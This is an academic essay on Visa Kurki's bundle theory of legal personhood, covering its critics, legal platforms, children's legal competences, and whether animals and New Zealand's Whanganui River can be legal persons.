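# Visa Kurki's "Legal Personhood" (2023) and the later development of his bundle theory

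## The bundle theory and the view it opposes

Legal personhood is the status that Western legal systems give to born human beings, called natural persons, and to companies, states and similar bodies, called artificial persons. Lawyers have usually defined a legal person as anything that holds, or can hold, legal rights or duties. Visa Kurki, a legal philosopher at the University of Helsinki, rejects this definition. He argues that a legal person holds a large number of particular rights, duties and powers, and that something can hold a few legal rights without being a legal person.

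Kurki's theory grew out of his master's thesis on the legal rights of animals. In the Lauterpacht Centre for International Law's interview *Dr Visa AJ Kurki*, he recalls finding almost everywhere in the literature the axiom that animals have no legal rights because they are not legal persons. The more he thought about this, the less sense it made to him. He completed a doctorate at Cambridge in 2017, and the chapter *Why Things Can Hold Rights* (2017) and the article *Animals, Slaves, and Corporations* (2017) already contain much of the argument. Oxford University Press published the full statement, *A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2019), and made it open access in August 2020. *Legal Personhood* (2023), a short open-access book in the Cambridge Elements series, restates the theory for a wider readership and extends it in places.

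The Element mainly clarifies the concept of a legal person, a classification that lawyers use, and what follows for an entity that falls under it. Kurki separates four questions: what it means to be a legal person, which entities are legal persons, which can be, and which should be. His theory is meant to answer the first. He does not set out to argue, for example, that some animals should receive the status. He also sets aside some other uses of "person" in legal scholarship, such as the rational agent that criminal law seems to presuppose.

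### Two theories of rights

Any definition of personhood in terms of rights depends on what a right is. English-speaking theorists usually start from the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld, who in 1913 distinguished several things that are all called rights. For example, Jane has a "right" to look at her neighbour's garden from her house, but this is only a permission, or liberty, so the neighbour may put up a tall fence. A claim-right is stronger because it corresponds to a duty that someone else owes.

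The will theory and the interest theory compete to explain what it takes to hold a claim-right. Suppose Maria owes Ali money. According to the will theory, Ali holds a right because he can demand payment or waive it, and so controls Maria's duty. According to the interest theory, he holds a right because her duty serves his interests. The theories agree about Ali but disagree about beings that cannot make such choices. Many will theorists deny that a dog has rights, because it cannot enforce or waive a duty. Under the interest theory, a dog can have rights because a law against cruelty imposes duties that serve its interest in not suffering. Kurki prefers the interest theory, but he thinks the usual definition of a legal person faces problems under either theory.

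### Four versions of one definition

Kurki calls that usual definition the Orthodox View, and the Element distinguishes four versions of it.

On the Rights-or-Duties View, an entity is a legal person if it holds any legal right or bears any legal duty. The Rights-and-Duties View requires both. A New York appellate court relied on this stricter view in 2014 when it refused to recognise a chimpanzee as a legal person, reasoning that chimpanzees cannot bear legal responsibilities. The Nonhuman Rights Project, which had brought the case, answered that many of the scholars the court cited consider rights alone sufficient. Kurki objects that infants cannot bear legal responsibilities either, yet nobody wants to conclude that they are not legal persons.

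The Capacity-for-Rights View, which dominates in civil-law countries such as Germany and France, makes personhood a precondition of rights. The legal system first has to recognise someone as a potential right-holder, and only then can that individual acquire rights. "Capacity" here means a legal status, which a legislature can grant or withhold, and has nothing to do with natural ability. The last version comes from the Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen, who identified the legal person with the rights and duties themselves. For Kelsen the human being is flesh and blood, while the person is a set of norms that jurists attribute to that human being. (Kurki keeps a use for this idea under another name, the legal platform.)

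Folková (2024) recounts in *Beyond Dualism(s)* that the 2019 book had a fifth version, on which a legal person is whatever can take part in legal relations. In the Element, Kurki drops it from the list and dismisses it in a footnote as untenable.

### Why Kurki rejects the Orthodox View

One problem with defining legal personhood by a single yes-or-no test is that it handles grey areas poorly. In the American South before the Civil War, owners could buy and sell slaves, yet the state could prosecute slaves for crimes, and slaves could appeal their convictions. They were legal persons for the purposes of criminal liability but not for most other purposes. Married women were a similar case under coverture, the common-law doctrine that merged a wife's legal status into her husband's. A husband managed his wife's land and took the rents, but he needed her consent to dispose of it. A yes-or-no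 test is also poorly suited to describing women's slow progress towards full legal personhood.

Kurki's more technical objection is what he calls the discrepancy problem. It consists of three claims that cannot all be true:

1. To be a legal person is to hold legal rights.
2. Animals hold legal rights, because animal welfare laws impose duties that serve their interests.
3. Animals are not legal persons.

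Kurki gives up the first claim. Giving up the second instead, by switching to the will theory, would mean that animals have no rights. But newborn children would have none either, as Kurki pointed out in 2017, and every Western legal system counts them as persons. Slaves are a problem under both theories. Their power to appeal a conviction looks like a right even to a will theorist, and under the interest theory they had more rights. For example, the South Carolina slave code of 1740 imposed a £700 penalty on anyone who wilfully killed a slave. Requiring duties as well as rights would exclude animals, which bear no duties, but it would also exclude infants and include slaves, who had both.

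One could also deny the third claim and say that animals have been legal persons ever since the first anti-cruelty statutes. Against this, Kurki relies on what he calls extensional beliefs, which are widely shared views about who is a legal person. Raffael Fasel's review *Shaving Ockham* (2021) lists those used in the 2019 book: living, born, sentient humans are legal persons and so are corporations; animals, foetuses and slaves are or were not; and the personhood of an infant differs from that of an adult of sound mind. The argument depends heavily on these beliefs, perhaps more than they can justify by themselves. A lawyer who thinks that animals are not persons only because they have no rights ought to reconsider on learning that they do have some. The belief is worth keeping if lawyers mean something more by it, for instance that a cow cannot own a field or bring a lawsuit and that a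 farmer can sell it, but this is already close to Kurki's own theory. Fasel thinks a simpler change would be enough, and ties personhood to fundamental rights only.

Kurki argues against the Capacity-for-Rights View by imagining a woman named Solveig, who can own property and enter into contracts, but whom anyone may hit or kill without legal consequences. Under that view, she is as much a legal person as anyone else. Kurki finds this "somewhat strange" and traces the oddity to the view's origins in private law. In private law, it makes sense to ask first whether someone is eligible for rights, because people later acquire rights through transactions and through wrongs done to them. In criminal law, a legislature protects people simply by prohibiting battery and murder, so separately announcing that they "can hold rights within criminal law" would add nothing. Kurki concludes that legal personhood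 consists partly in being eligible for certain rights and duties and partly in actually having some.

The example does not prove that Solveig is not a legal person. No single element is essential on Kurki's own theory, so she could still count as one for some purposes. But any adequate account should allow us to say that something important is missing in her case, and the capacity version does not.

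### The incidents of legal personhood

Kurki models his alternative on ownership, which many property theorists explain as a bundle of separate rights and duties. Owners can normally use, sell or destroy what they own, but the law may forbid the owner of a master painting to destroy it without ending their ownership. Legal personhood is similar on the Bundle Theory. It is a cluster property, which means that a thing has it by meeting enough of a list of criteria. There is no sharp boundary, and no fixed set of criteria that every case must meet. The elements of the bundle are the incidents of legal personhood, and ordinary adults and corporations hold all or nearly all of them.

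The incidents are either passive or active. Passive incidents require no ability to act, so an infant can hold them, while active incidents treat their holder as an agent. Kurki adapted these labels from the Scottish legal philosopher Neil MacCormick and prefers them to the common phrase "legal capacity", which is ambiguous. In civil-law theory even a newborn has legal capacity, but in the United Nations disability convention the phrase refers to the power to decide about one's own affairs.

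Kurki illustrates the list by comparing an animal with an infant, Mari, and with an adult, again named Solveig, who this time has the normal protections. In a typical Western legal system, the three compare roughly as follows.

| Incident | Animal | Mari, an infant | Solveig, an adult |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Passive, substantive** | | | |
| Fundamental protection of life, liberty and bodily integrity | Weak: welfare laws forbid some maltreatment | Yes | Yes |
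| Capacity to benefit from special rights, such as rights under a contract | No | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity to own property | No | Yes | Yes |
| Insusceptibility to being owned | No | Yes | Yes |
| **Passive, remedy** | | | |
| Standing before courts and other officials | Usually no | Yes, through a representative | Yes |
| Victim status in criminal law | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity to undergo legal harms | Usually no | Yes | Yes |
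| **Active** | | | |
| Legal competences | No | No | Yes |
| Legal responsibility | No | No | Yes |

The substantive incidents determine what others owe Mari, and the remedy incidents determine what can happen when they fail to meet those obligations. If someone injures her, the law recognises the injury as a harm to Mari herself, so the wrongdoer may have to compensate her, and her representative can sue in her name. If the injury is serious enough, she also counts as the victim of a crime. A cruelty statute may protect an injured cow, but the cow normally has no standing and no claim to damages. The difference between Mari and the cow is therefore much larger than the difference between having rights and having none, and it would remain large even if the cow's protections were much stronger.

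Unlike Mari, Solveig has the active incidents of legal personhood. One is legal competence, the power to bring about a legal change intentionally, for example by making a contract. Mari can be a party to a contract, but someone else has to conclude it for her, whereas Solveig decides for herself which contracts to enter and whether to sue over them. The other is what Kurki calls onerous legal personhood, which means that Solveig answers for what she does in criminal law, tort law and elsewhere. Both incidents require some understanding of what contracts and obligations are.

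According to Folková, the 2019 monograph named three substantive incidents and treated insusceptibility to being owned as part of the capacity to own property. The Element lists the two separately, which seems right, because a slave in ancient Rome could own property with the master's permission while still being owned.

Kurki does not say how many incidents make a legal person, which is an obvious weakness of the theory. Folková reports that the 2019 book instead justifies the grouping by its function, because the incidents meet the needs of society only in combination. In the Element, Kurki concedes that the Orthodox View is easier to explain and draws a clearer line. In a passage of the 2019 book that Fasel quotes, he called the Bundle Theory "significantly more complicated", but he argued there that a simpler explanation is better only if other things are equal. He also now uses a separate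 term, "legal subject", for anything that holds a right or a duty.

The missing threshold may matter less in practice than one would expect. According to Kurki, lawyers mostly infer personhood from what they already know of an entity's legal situation, and only sometimes use it as a premise. They use it as a premise mainly when it comes in a ready-made package such as "natural person" or "limited liability company". A lawyer who knows that someone is a natural person can infer that they have standing and can acquire private-law rights, unless a special rule defeats the inference. This inference relies on the package and does not require a general theory of how many incidents are enough for personhood.

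### Persons, things, and neither

The Orthodox View usually comes with the broader claim that everything is either a person or a thing. Jurists often trace this division to the Roman author Gaius, whose textbook dealt with persons, things and actions in turn. Kurki doubts this origin, because Gaius discussed slaves under both persons and things, and his law of persons was about differences of status, such as being free or a slave. The strict division seems to have come later. The sixteenth-century French jurist Hugues Doneau made "person" a technical starting point for legal analysis, and Hermann Vultejus in Germany seems to have been the first to claim that slaves were not persons. Friedrich Carl von Savigny later equated personhood with the capacity for rights. John Austin, who had studied in Bonn, brought the scheme into English jurisprudence, though he still classed slaves as persons.

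Kurki proposes to define a legal thing as something that can be owned. If "thing" meant only "whatever is not a person", the category would contain cars, cows, quarks and numbers, which have nothing of legal interest in common. On Kurki's definition, being a thing has legal consequences, since rules about sale and theft apply to whatever can be owned. The definition also implies that changing a label can make little difference. The German Civil Code has stated since 1990 that animals are not things, but it applies the rules on things to them unless otherwise provided, so they are still things in Kurki's sense.

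If a thing is defined as something that can be owned, then someone can be neither a person nor a thing in law. Outlawry in medieval England and Sweden, for example, banished people and stripped them of their rights. Outlaws lost the protections of a person but did not become anyone's property. The law enforced the sale of slaves and treated taking them as theft, whereas it would neither enforce nor forbid the sale of an outlaw, and taking an outlaw was not theft.

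Something can be both a person and property. Slaves in the United States were property, but they were also persons to the limited extent that criminal law held them responsible. Business corporations are a more familiar but less clear example. They own assets and have owners, but Kurki grants that this example is contestable because shareholders may own only the stock and not the company.

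## Legal subjects, legal platforms and degrees of agency

Fasel thinks a simpler definition could replace the long list of incidents. On his Fundamental Rights View, a legal person is anything that holds fundamental legal rights. These are like human rights, except that animals could hold them too. They protect basic interests, they do not easily give way to other people's interests, and their holder or a representative can enforce them in court.

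Fasel draws this view from Steven Wise and Gary Francione, two leading advocates of animal rights, and complains that Kurki misread both as supporters of the Orthodox View. Wise accepted that some cruelty statutes had already given animals claim-rights, but he wanted them to have the stronger "dignity rights" to bodily integrity and liberty. Francione agreed that animals have many rights on a simple application of Hohfeld's analysis, but he did not regard these as true rights. Kurki's reading has some support, since Wise also wrote that legal relations can exist only between persons, and Fasel admits that both writers are ambiguous.

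Whatever Wise and Francione meant, the Fundamental Rights View fits the extensional beliefs fairly well. Born human beings have human rights, slaves lacked them, and animals usually have only weaker protections. Foetuses are a harder case, since the constitutions of Slovakia and Chile extend some fundamental rights to them, as Fasel mentions in a footnote. His definition therefore seems to make them legal persons there.

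Corporations are a bigger problem for Fasel's definition. He counts them as persons because many jurisdictions give them fundamental rights, such as the right to property. According to Kurki, European law typically does not treat business corporations as holders of human or constitutional rights, yet they are legal persons in Europe. That generalisation is too strong, because the first protocol to the European Convention on Human Rights protects the possessions of "every natural or legal person". But even where a company has such a right, it does not seem to be what makes the company a person. If a country's constitution stopped protecting companies' property, they could still own things, make contracts and go to court, and lawyers would still call them legal persons. Fasel also sets duties aside, so his definition does not cover the criminal responsibility of slaves, which is the main way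 the law treated them as persons.

Fasel suspects that the Fundamental Rights View is right for public law, and that the Orthodox View may be right for private law. He therefore raises a second objection, that Kurki has only one bundle when there may be several kinds of legal personhood that overlap without sharing any single feature. Kurki justifies the single bundle by its function, but Fasel replies that Kurki never explains what that function is. Some courts seem to work with more than one notion of legal personhood. In 2020 the Swiss Federal Supreme Court considered a citizens' initiative to give fundamental rights to primates, and found that the Civil Code's definition of a person does not apply in every area of Swiss law. An Oregon court treated a horse as a "person" under a doctrine that lets police enter private property to protect persons in an emergency.

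### Subjects who are not persons

Kurki's best reply to both objections is to distinguish legal persons from legal subjects. The distinction already appears in the 2019 book, in a passage quoted by Fasel that describes legal subjecthood as "one's status within a field of law". Kurki developed this idea from the Polish legal theorist Tomasz Pietrzykowski. In the Element, Kurki adds a general sense that covers every holder of a right or duty, and explains in more detail what being a subject of a particular field involves.

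One reason for the addition is linguistic. German lawyers use *Rechtssubjekt* as a synonym for "legal person", and French lawyers use *sujet de droit*, but such terms can also mean "subject of rights". In these languages the Orthodox View sounds almost true by definition, whereas the Bundle Theory seems to say that an animal can have rights without being a subject of rights. Kurki acknowledges this as a strength of the Orthodox View. With two terms, he can say that the animal is a legal subject but not a legal person.

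His simplest example is contract law, where he separates passive from active subjects and the substance of the law from its procedure.

| | Passive subject | Active subject |
|---|---|---|
| **Substantive** | Can be a party to a contract | Can conclude contracts and bear contractual duties |
| **Procedural** | Can be a party to a lawsuit over a contract | Can decide, for example, to sue over a contract |

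The infant Mari is a passive subject of contract law and the adult Solveig is also an active one. Animals are normally neither.

In criminal law, by contrast, Kurki finds that Finland protects the interests of four groups in a way that gives them rights: natural persons, artificial persons, foetuses and animals. A Finnish dog is therefore a passive subject of criminal law, although it is not a subject of contract law at all. The procedural categories do not simply follow the substantive ones. After a homicide, for example, certain relatives usually have the procedural status of victim, which Nordic lawyers describe as owning the case. Being a defendant is a passive status, because a Finnish court can convict someone who is no longer of sound mind if they were of sound mind when they committed the crime.

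Kurki calls the result "at least a partial compromise" between formal and substantive views. Formal views explain what a legal subject is, and substantive views such as his own explain what a legal person is. Kurki is conceding that supporters of the Orthodox View described something that exists and matters, though he thinks they were wrong to call it legal personhood. The two sides still disagree about whether lawyers also need a second, richer concept.

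The compromise answers much of Fasel's second objection. If the law gave primates fundamental rights, Kurki could say that they had become subjects of fundamental rights law while remaining outside most of private law. Fasel anticipated this reply and thinks it gains little. Kurki had written that if a chimpanzee named Tommy had won his case, "subject of habeas corpus", the remedy against unlawful detention, would have been an apt description of him. The courts and the Nonhuman Rights Project already speak of a "person for the purposes of habeas corpus" without difficulty. Both phrases describe the same legal position, so I do not think practical convenience can decide between them.

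Fasel also objects that the distinction conflicts with established usage in civil-law countries, and this objection is harder to answer. According to Folková, the Czech Civil Code defines legal personhood as the capacity to have rights and obligations, and allows only persons to have them. A theorist can still argue that Czech animals have rights in the sense of the interest theory, but calling them legal subjects without personhood contradicts the wording of the code.

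Kurki says very little about the Fundamental Rights View. In the Element, he mentions it as a new formulation of the Orthodox View that keeps the old view's simplicity, and he offers no argument against it. This classification is odd. By Kurki's own account, any right is enough on a formal view, while a substantive view requires a more specific legal status, and Fasel requires rights of a specific and demanding kind. The two theories are closer than either author suggests. Kurki and Fasel agree that weak rights are not enough, but disagree about whether only fundamental rights matter. The example of corporations favours Kurki on that question, but his answer is more complicated than Fasel's, and the extra term makes it slightly more so.

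The distinction does not settle where personhood begins. Kurki now writes that legal personhood can be seen as having a specific subject status in various areas of law. One would then have to ask in which areas, and in how many, an entity must be a subject, rather than how many incidents it needs. Kurki's functional argument helps explain why certain incidents belong in one bundle. For example, he notes that ownership can give rise to standing, because an owner needs a way to enforce property rights, and also to a capacity to suffer legal harm. But the argument gives no reason to place the boundary at one point rather than another.

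### Mary and Mary Inc.

Lawyers also use "legal person" in two senses, for a status and for a construct, and Kurki thinks this has caused a good deal of confusion. When a master freed a slave, an existing human being acquired a new status. When a company sets up a subsidiary to hold some of its assets, it is hard to find anything that existed beforehand and has now become a person, and the law seems simply to have created something. Kurki describes legal personhood as "systematically ambiguous" between the two senses, and credits the phrase to Amin Ebrahimi Afrouzi's review *Visa A.J. Kurki, A Theory of Legal Personhood* (2020).

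Kurki resolves the ambiguity by reserving "legal person" for the entity that has the status and calling the construct a legal platform. He had already used this solution in his 2019 book. Folková quotes the book's definitions of both terms, and in a later chapter, *The Legal Personhood of Artificial Intelligences*, Kurki treats the platform as an established tool.

In the Element's main example, Mary opens a veterinary practice and sets up a one-person company, Mary Inc., to keep its finances apart from her own. She can now sign contracts and own property under two legal identities. Each is a platform, and a platform has three features:

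- It has a name, such as "Mary" or "Mary Inc."
- Its rights and duties affect one another. If Mary Inc. goes bankrupt because of a loan from one creditor, its other creditors may lose money too.
- It is separate from other platforms, though often only to a degree. The creditors of Mary Inc. cannot recover from Mary's personal assets, but Mary's personal creditors can typically reach the company, because she owns it.

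Mary can also sell Mary Inc., and the platform then attaches to someone else. Her personal platform stays with her from birth to death. Kurki adds that a platform consists only of its rights and duties.

Kurki uses the distinction to reconcile two views of corporations. John Searle holds that founding a corporation creates it "out of thin air", since no existing object turns into one. Frank Hindriks replies that an organisation consists of its members, who together have a particular status. According to Kurki, both can be right, because Searle is talking about the platform and Hindriks about the organised group to which it attaches.

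This works well for a company with many members, but Mary Inc. has no group behind it. Most lawyers would say that Mary and her company are two legal persons. On Kurki's definitions there seems to be one legal person with two platforms, although he elsewhere lists one-person companies among artificial persons. If Mary sells the company to Ali, a supplier with an unpaid invoice still has the same debtor, Mary Inc., even though the human being behind it has changed. The platform matters to the supplier, so it is easy to see why lawyers came to call it a person.

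Paweł Banaś accepts that the term is ambiguous but sees a deeper problem. In *Ontology of Legal Personhood* (2025), Banaś argues that if "legal person" can refer to the entitlements themselves, then something distinct from their holder must exist, and a theory should explain what kind of thing it is. Kurki's answer is that it is only a set of legal positions. This avoids adding a mysterious extra entity but leaves open what legal positions are and how they fit into the natural world. Daniel Barták, in *Může právní subjektivita uniknout fikcionalismu?* (2026), argues that the Bundle Theory cannot do without fictions. How damaging this is depends on the kind of fiction. Kurki already accepts that corporations are fictions in the broad sense that they exist, like money, because of people's beliefs and attitudes. The objection would be more damaging if the theory required lawyers to pretend that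 something false is true.

A platform must also attach to something outside the law, and Kurki thinks only some things qualify. Folková observes that his argument here is no longer purely analytical, because it relies on a moral claim about which beings matter for their own sake. In the Element, Kurki accepts that the question is partly ethical. Folková is right, but her point applies only to the part of the theory that limits who can be a person. Someone who rejects Kurki's moral claim can still use his list of incidents and his concept of a platform.

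### From infant to adult

Platforms also help explain the legal position of infants. Suppose a baby named Lauri inherits a house on which the owner must pay an annual tax. Many common-law countries avoid the question of whether Lauri has a duty to pay by placing a child's property in trust for the child. In many civil-law countries Lauri owns the house directly, although someone else administers it and he may only enjoy it. Lawyers there would probably say that Lauri has the duty to pay the tax, but Kurki objects that nobody expects him to do anything.

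Kurki describes the situation as a triangle between Lauri, his guardian Maria and Lauri's platform. The house and the tax duty are both in the platform. Lauri is its beneficiary, and Maria must administer it in his name and for his benefit. While she is his guardian, she bears the duties in it. If another guardian replaces her, that person takes over the duties, which are still identified as part of Lauri's affairs. Kurki suggests calling these duties "proxy duties".

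This is more accurate than saying that a newborn owes tax, but "Maria bears the duty" also needs qualifying. She would normally pay from Lauri's money, and if the tax went unpaid, the authorities would presumably look first to his property, not hers. Her duty is to act, while the cost falls on the assets in the platform. The triangle can accommodate this because it separates the person who acts from the bundle of assets and liabilities.

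Kurki places what he calls dependent legal personhood between the infant and the independent adult. This distinction too dates from 2019, when he used it to analyse AI systems. He later applied it to children, and parts of the Element's discussion come from an article he published in 2021. He adds a more detailed account of the stages between infancy and independent adulthood.

Under the UN Convention on the Rights of the Child, even young children have a right to be heard. Adults must give their views "due weight" but can still decide against them. A legal competence is stronger because the holder's decision has legal effect. Kurki distinguishes three kinds. With a negative competence, a child can block a change someone else has started. With a dependent competence, the child can bring about a change, but a parent or guardian must approve it or can veto or cancel it. With an independent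 competence, the child needs nobody else's agreement.

The Finnish Act on the Freedom of Religion contains all three. Until Lauri, a hypothetical boy in Finland, is 12, the people who have custody of him decide together which religious community he belongs to, if any. From 12 he has a negative competence, because they need his written consent to enrol or withdraw him. At 13, for example, he can stop them from taking him out of a church, but he cannot leave if they want him to stay. At 15 he gains a dependent competence and can join or resign on his own initiative with their written consent. He also keeps his veto, so until he is 18 neither he nor they can change his membership without the other's consent. At 18 he can decide alone.

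The negative competence does not fit Kurki's general definition perfectly, because a 12-year-old who refuses consent changes nothing. One could reply that giving consent does change something by removing the last obstacle to the parents' decision. Even so, the child can only respond to what others propose, which is much weaker agency than being able to start the process.

The Finnish rules cover only religious affiliation, and a child may have more or less control in other matters. Responsibility is a separate question, and Kurki notes that even relatively young children can bear some of it. It is therefore difficult to give a single age at which a child becomes an active legal person. The theory's lack of a sharp boundary seems to be an advantage here, because the law does not draw one either.

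Kurki sees a similar development in disability law. Legal systems have traditionally denied people with cognitive disabilities the competence to run their own affairs, and sometimes to consent to medical treatment or sex. The UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities requires states to recognise their legal capacity "on an equal basis with others", which Kurki takes to mean mainly their legal competences. Under the older model of substituted decision-making, someone else decides in the person's best interests, even against their will. In the newer model, supported decision-making, people who know the person well may help them decide, but the person can refuse this help at any time.

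The parallel with children is limited because children acquire competences gradually, while the convention's approach is universal. Kurki quotes the UN special rapporteur Catalina Devandas Aguilar, who says states must recognise this capacity for everyone with a disability, including people who need more intensive support. This is hard to reconcile with Kurki's view that active legal personhood requires some understanding of things like contracts. A person with a very severe cognitive disability may lack that understanding even with the best support. The supporters would then in effect be making the decision in that person's name, much as Maria does for Lauri, and it is unclear whether the person would hold more than a nominal competence.

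## What can be a legal person: the cases of rivers and animals

The Bundle Theory explains what a legal person is, but does not settle which things can be legal persons or which should be. People easily confuse these last two questions. In *Can Nature Hold Rights?* (2022), Kurki recalls asking a Facebook group of legal philosophers for work on whether natural entities can hold legal rights. One member suggested that Kurki really wanted to know whether the law should give them any.

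Arguments about what should be a legal person can be moral or practical. A chimpanzee may deserve the status for its own sake, whereas companies have it because it is useful. Neither kind of argument automatically binds a judge. The natural-law theorist John Finnis thinks courts should start from a just account of who is a person and interpret the constitution to fit it. Legal positivists hold that the law depends on social facts, such as what a legislature has enacted. For them, as Kurki explains, the answer varies between legal systems. A constitution that promises equality might give judges a legal reason to recognise animals, but otherwise the question is mostly moral and political.

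### The Anything-Goes View

Many lawyers hold what Kurki calls the Anything-Goes View, that a legal authority can make anything, or almost anything, a legal person. David Gunkel and Jordan Wales, for example, write that AI systems can be legal persons because a head of state, a legislature or a court need only decide that they are. The Only-Persons View requires a legal person to be a person already in some moral or metaphysical sense. Kurki holds the Some-Limits View, which lies between the two. He thinks the possible legal persons are mainly sentient beings, which have subjective experiences, and group agents, which are organised groups that can act as a unit. AI systems are a possible third case.

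To show that there must be some limit on what can be a legal person, Kurki asks whether a legislature could make one of the sip of coffee he took at 5.35 pm on 26 June 2022. It is hard to understand what such a law would mean. The example is consistent with the claim that "almost anything" can be a legal person, and a river is a much better candidate than a sip. But anyone who accepts the example has to explain where the limit lies.

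One objection is that legal positivists cannot accept any such limit on what can be a legal person. If the law is whatever the legislature enacts, then a river becomes a legal person when the legislature declares it one. Michael Hartney argues similarly that if a legislature declares by statute that trees have rights, then they have them, whatever philosophers think.

Kurki replies that a law can be valid even if its wording is not the best description of what it does. Legislation creates companies, but scholars can still argue about whether a company is anything more than the people in it. In another example, which Kurki borrows from Kelsen, the German Commercial Code treated goods as approved if the buyer did not return them in time. The provision attached the same consequences to failing to return the goods as to approving them, and nobody had to believe that the buyer had really approved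 them.

Kurki also imagines a corrupt elite that sets up a legal person called the Great Spaghetti Monster, declares it a god and collects public money as its mouthpiece. A judge applying this law may have to reason as if the monster existed, but a theorist can explain the arrangement without doing so.

This reply works against the claim that a statute's wording settles the matter. Kurki adds that many prominent positivists accept limits on who can hold rights, so accepting such limits is consistent with positivism. But the reply does not show that rivers fall outside those limits. A supporter of the Anything-Goes View could argue instead that a legal person is just anything in whose name officials administer a set of rights. Kurki accepts that the matter needs argument and that his whole theory may be mistaken.

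People also defend the Anything-Goes View by pointing to companies. They argue that if the law can treat something invisible as a person, it can do the same for a river. Kurki answers with his distinction between persons and platforms. If "company" means the platform, asking what can be one makes as little sense as asking what can be a debt. If it means the organised group, the example shows that groups of people can be legal persons. Such groups have aims and interests, much as individuals do, so we can conclude little about rivers from them.

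### From claim-rights to sentience

Kurki's positive argument about passive legal personhood has three premises:

1. A passive legal person must be able to hold claim-rights.
2. Only something with a stake in how things go for it, which others can therefore wrong, can hold claim-rights.
3. Only sentient beings have such a stake.

The argument that rivers, trees and ecosystems cannot be passive legal persons has three premises: passive legal persons must hold claim-rights, only beings with interests can hold claim-rights, and rivers, trees and ecosystems have no interests. The first premise follows fairly directly from the Bundle Theory, because the incidents that an infant holds are mostly claim-rights. The other two are more controversial. The second relies on the interest theory of rights, and some philosophers would reject the third because they attribute interests more widely. Paul Taylor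 thinks that every organism has a good of its own, because its activities tend to keep it alive. Kurki cites Sune Holm's objection that flames and hurricanes also maintain themselves, so such accounts would give them interests too.

Kurki also draws on Christine Korsgaard, who distinguishes two ways something can be good for a thing. Petrol is good for a car because it helps the car function, but a car has no point of view from which this matters. An animal experiences its own condition as good or bad. According to Kurki, someone who neglects a plant in their care may breach a duty, but does not wrong the plant.

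Matthew Kramer reaches nearly the same conclusion for a different reason. He grants that even rivers and paintings have interests, but he thinks that rights can be held only by beings of ultimate value, whose value does not derive from their value to anyone else. Joseph Raz agrees that right-holders must have ultimate value but denies that animals have it. Raz and Kramer can agree on all the facts about a dog and still disagree about whether it can hold rights.

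The sentience requirement is also hard to reconcile with the legal status of some humans. Lawyers regard permanently comatose people and infants born with anencephaly, who lack most of the brain, as legal persons, although they are not sentient. Kurki calls these cases "exceedingly difficult" and says that one possible conclusion is that such people cannot hold rights. That conclusion would be a serious drawback, because he objects to the will theory for denying rights to newborn children. He makes a separate exception for groups, which are not sentient themselves but consist of sentient beings.

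### The Whanganui River

In 2017 New Zealand's Parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person under the name Te Awa Tupua. The Act followed an agreement between the Crown and the Whanganui Iwi, the Māori people of the river. The Act describes Te Awa Tupua as "an indivisible and living whole" that runs from the mountains to the sea and has physical and metaphysical elements. It also gives Te Awa Tupua all the rights, powers, duties and liabilities of a legal person.

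Te Awa Tupua has several of the incidents on Kurki's list, since it can own property and make contracts. Ecuador's constitution gives nature, or Pacha Mama, a right to respect for its existence, but nature there cannot own anything or enter into a contract. Kurki would therefore describe Pacha Mama as a declared subject of rights and not as a legal person.

New Zealand's arrangement is an example of direct legal personhood, because the Act declares the river itself a legal person. Under indirect legal personhood, the law sets up a separate body to look after a natural entity. The Australian state of Victoria, for instance, has created the Victorian Environmental Water Holder to manage water for its rivers and wetlands, without declaring any river a person. Kurki argues that direct personhood for a river is, on analysis, always indirect.

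This is easiest to see with active personhood. If the Whanganui floods a farm, it makes sense for the administrators to pay compensation out of Te Awa Tupua's funds, but not to ask whether the river intended the damage or could have foreseen it. Richard Tur imagined a contract under which a society owes a river goats if the water rises, and Kurki asks how the usual doctrines of mistake or unforeseeable events could apply to the river's side of the bargain. Someone could agree with Te Awa Tupua to clear plastic from the water for a fee, but human beings would have to conclude the contract and make the payment.

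An infant, like a river, cannot act, so the harder question is who the passive party is. On Kurki's reading, Te Awa Tupua is a legal platform, and its administrators owe their duties to all the sentient beings that depend on the river, taken as a collective beneficiary. Folková reports that in the 2019 book he called the platform's connection to the physical river a "weak attachment", too weak to make the river the person. He also allows that some arrangements for natural entities may be more like a foundation, whose administrators carry out a purpose without representing anyone.

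The comparison with foundations weakens his conclusion. Kurki lists foundations among the artificial persons that Western law recognises. If a foundation can be a legal person in the ordinary sense without any beneficiary, then so can Te Awa Tupua. He denies only that the water, the bed and the banks hold the rights, and some people who call the river a legal person may not have meant that they do.

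Others do mean it, and whether they are right depends partly on what the river is. Kurki accepts that if the river really is a living and spiritual whole, it probably has interests and perhaps agency, so it could be a legal person by his criteria. This is much less clear on a secular view. Raimo Siltala, a professor of jurisprudence at the University of Turku, sees no inherent objection to appointing a priesthood to speak for a sacred river or rock. Kurki replies, similarly, that it makes sense for the priests to treat the rock as a person if they believe it has a will, but he thinks that belief is mistaken.

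Folková objects that Kurki treats the river mainly as a body of water, whereas Māori thought does not separate the river's sentient parts from the rest. She suggests that legal theory may need a different ontology, or account of what exists, and considers new materialism, which regards matter as active and all things as entangled. She admits that the wider consequences of this approach for legal theory are still unclear. But her criticism does show that Kurki's analysis is less neutral than it may look, because it assumes a secular picture of the world, even though it is, as he says, independent of any particular legal system.

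Kurki does not oppose such laws. One reason for them is practical. Pollution may harm many people slightly, so that nobody has enough at stake to sue, and a legal person that represents the river can bring these interests together. Indirect personhood would usually do this just as well. The other reason is symbolic, since calling the river a person shows respect for the Māori view of it. Similarly, same-sex couples could reasonably object to being offered "civil partnerships" instead of marriage, even if the legal effects were exactly the same. Kurki regards the river's personhood as a legal fiction that may well be justified. He compares it to an English case of 1775 in which the court treated Minorca as part of London so that a wrongfully imprisoned man could get justice.

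### Is the question worth asking?

Siltala (2021), in *Earth, Wind, and Fire, and other dilemmas*, asks what lawyers need the concept of legal personhood for. He argues that they should examine the specific rights and duties that legislation and court decisions give an entity, not whether it has the status of a person. For the Whanganui River, this would mean asking who can sue a polluter, who receives the damages and how the administrators may spend them. These questions matter most in practice, and lawyers can answer them without deciding whether the river is a person. Kurki partly agrees, since he too thinks that lawyers mostly infer personhood from an entity's legal situation. But dropping the word "person" would not settle the disagreement, because one can still ask whether a polluter owes a duty to the river or to those who depend on it.

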